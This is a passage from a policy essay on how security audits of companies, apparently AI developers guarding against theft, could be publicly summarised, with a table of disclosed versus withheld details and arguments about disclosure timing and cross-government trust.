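| Subject | Public summary | Kept for the regulator and the company |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The level tested, such as SL3, and whether cloud providers were included | Names of the buildings and systems |
| Testers | Who they were, and how many weeks and how much money they had | The methods they used |
| Result | Whether they got the dummy file out | The route they took, and how long the company took to notice |
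| Weaknesses | How many serious ones they found, and how many the company repaired on time | A description of each |
| Gaps | Anything the company would not let them test | The reasons, where these are secret |

The last row would probably be the most informative. If a summary reports no serious weaknesses but the testers couldn't approach employees, they didn't test whether employees could be bribed, and readers should know that.

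Thieves could use a published failure to choose a target. Withholding the result can also expose the company, because if nine of ten developers announce in March that they have passed, thieves know to try the tenth. The regulator could give a company that fails 90 days to fix the weakness and retake the test, then publish both results together. Each company's summary would come out on its own date, so a delay of a few weeks would reveal little. The company's government would learn of the failure immediately and could require the company to cut some connections in the meantime, even if that slowed service for paying customers.

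A rival government would still have reason to doubt the summary, since the auditors would come from the company's own country or its allies. Its intelligence service might have better evidence. A service that has tried and failed for a year to break into a company knows more about the company's security than most auditors do, but has no reason to publish its findings.
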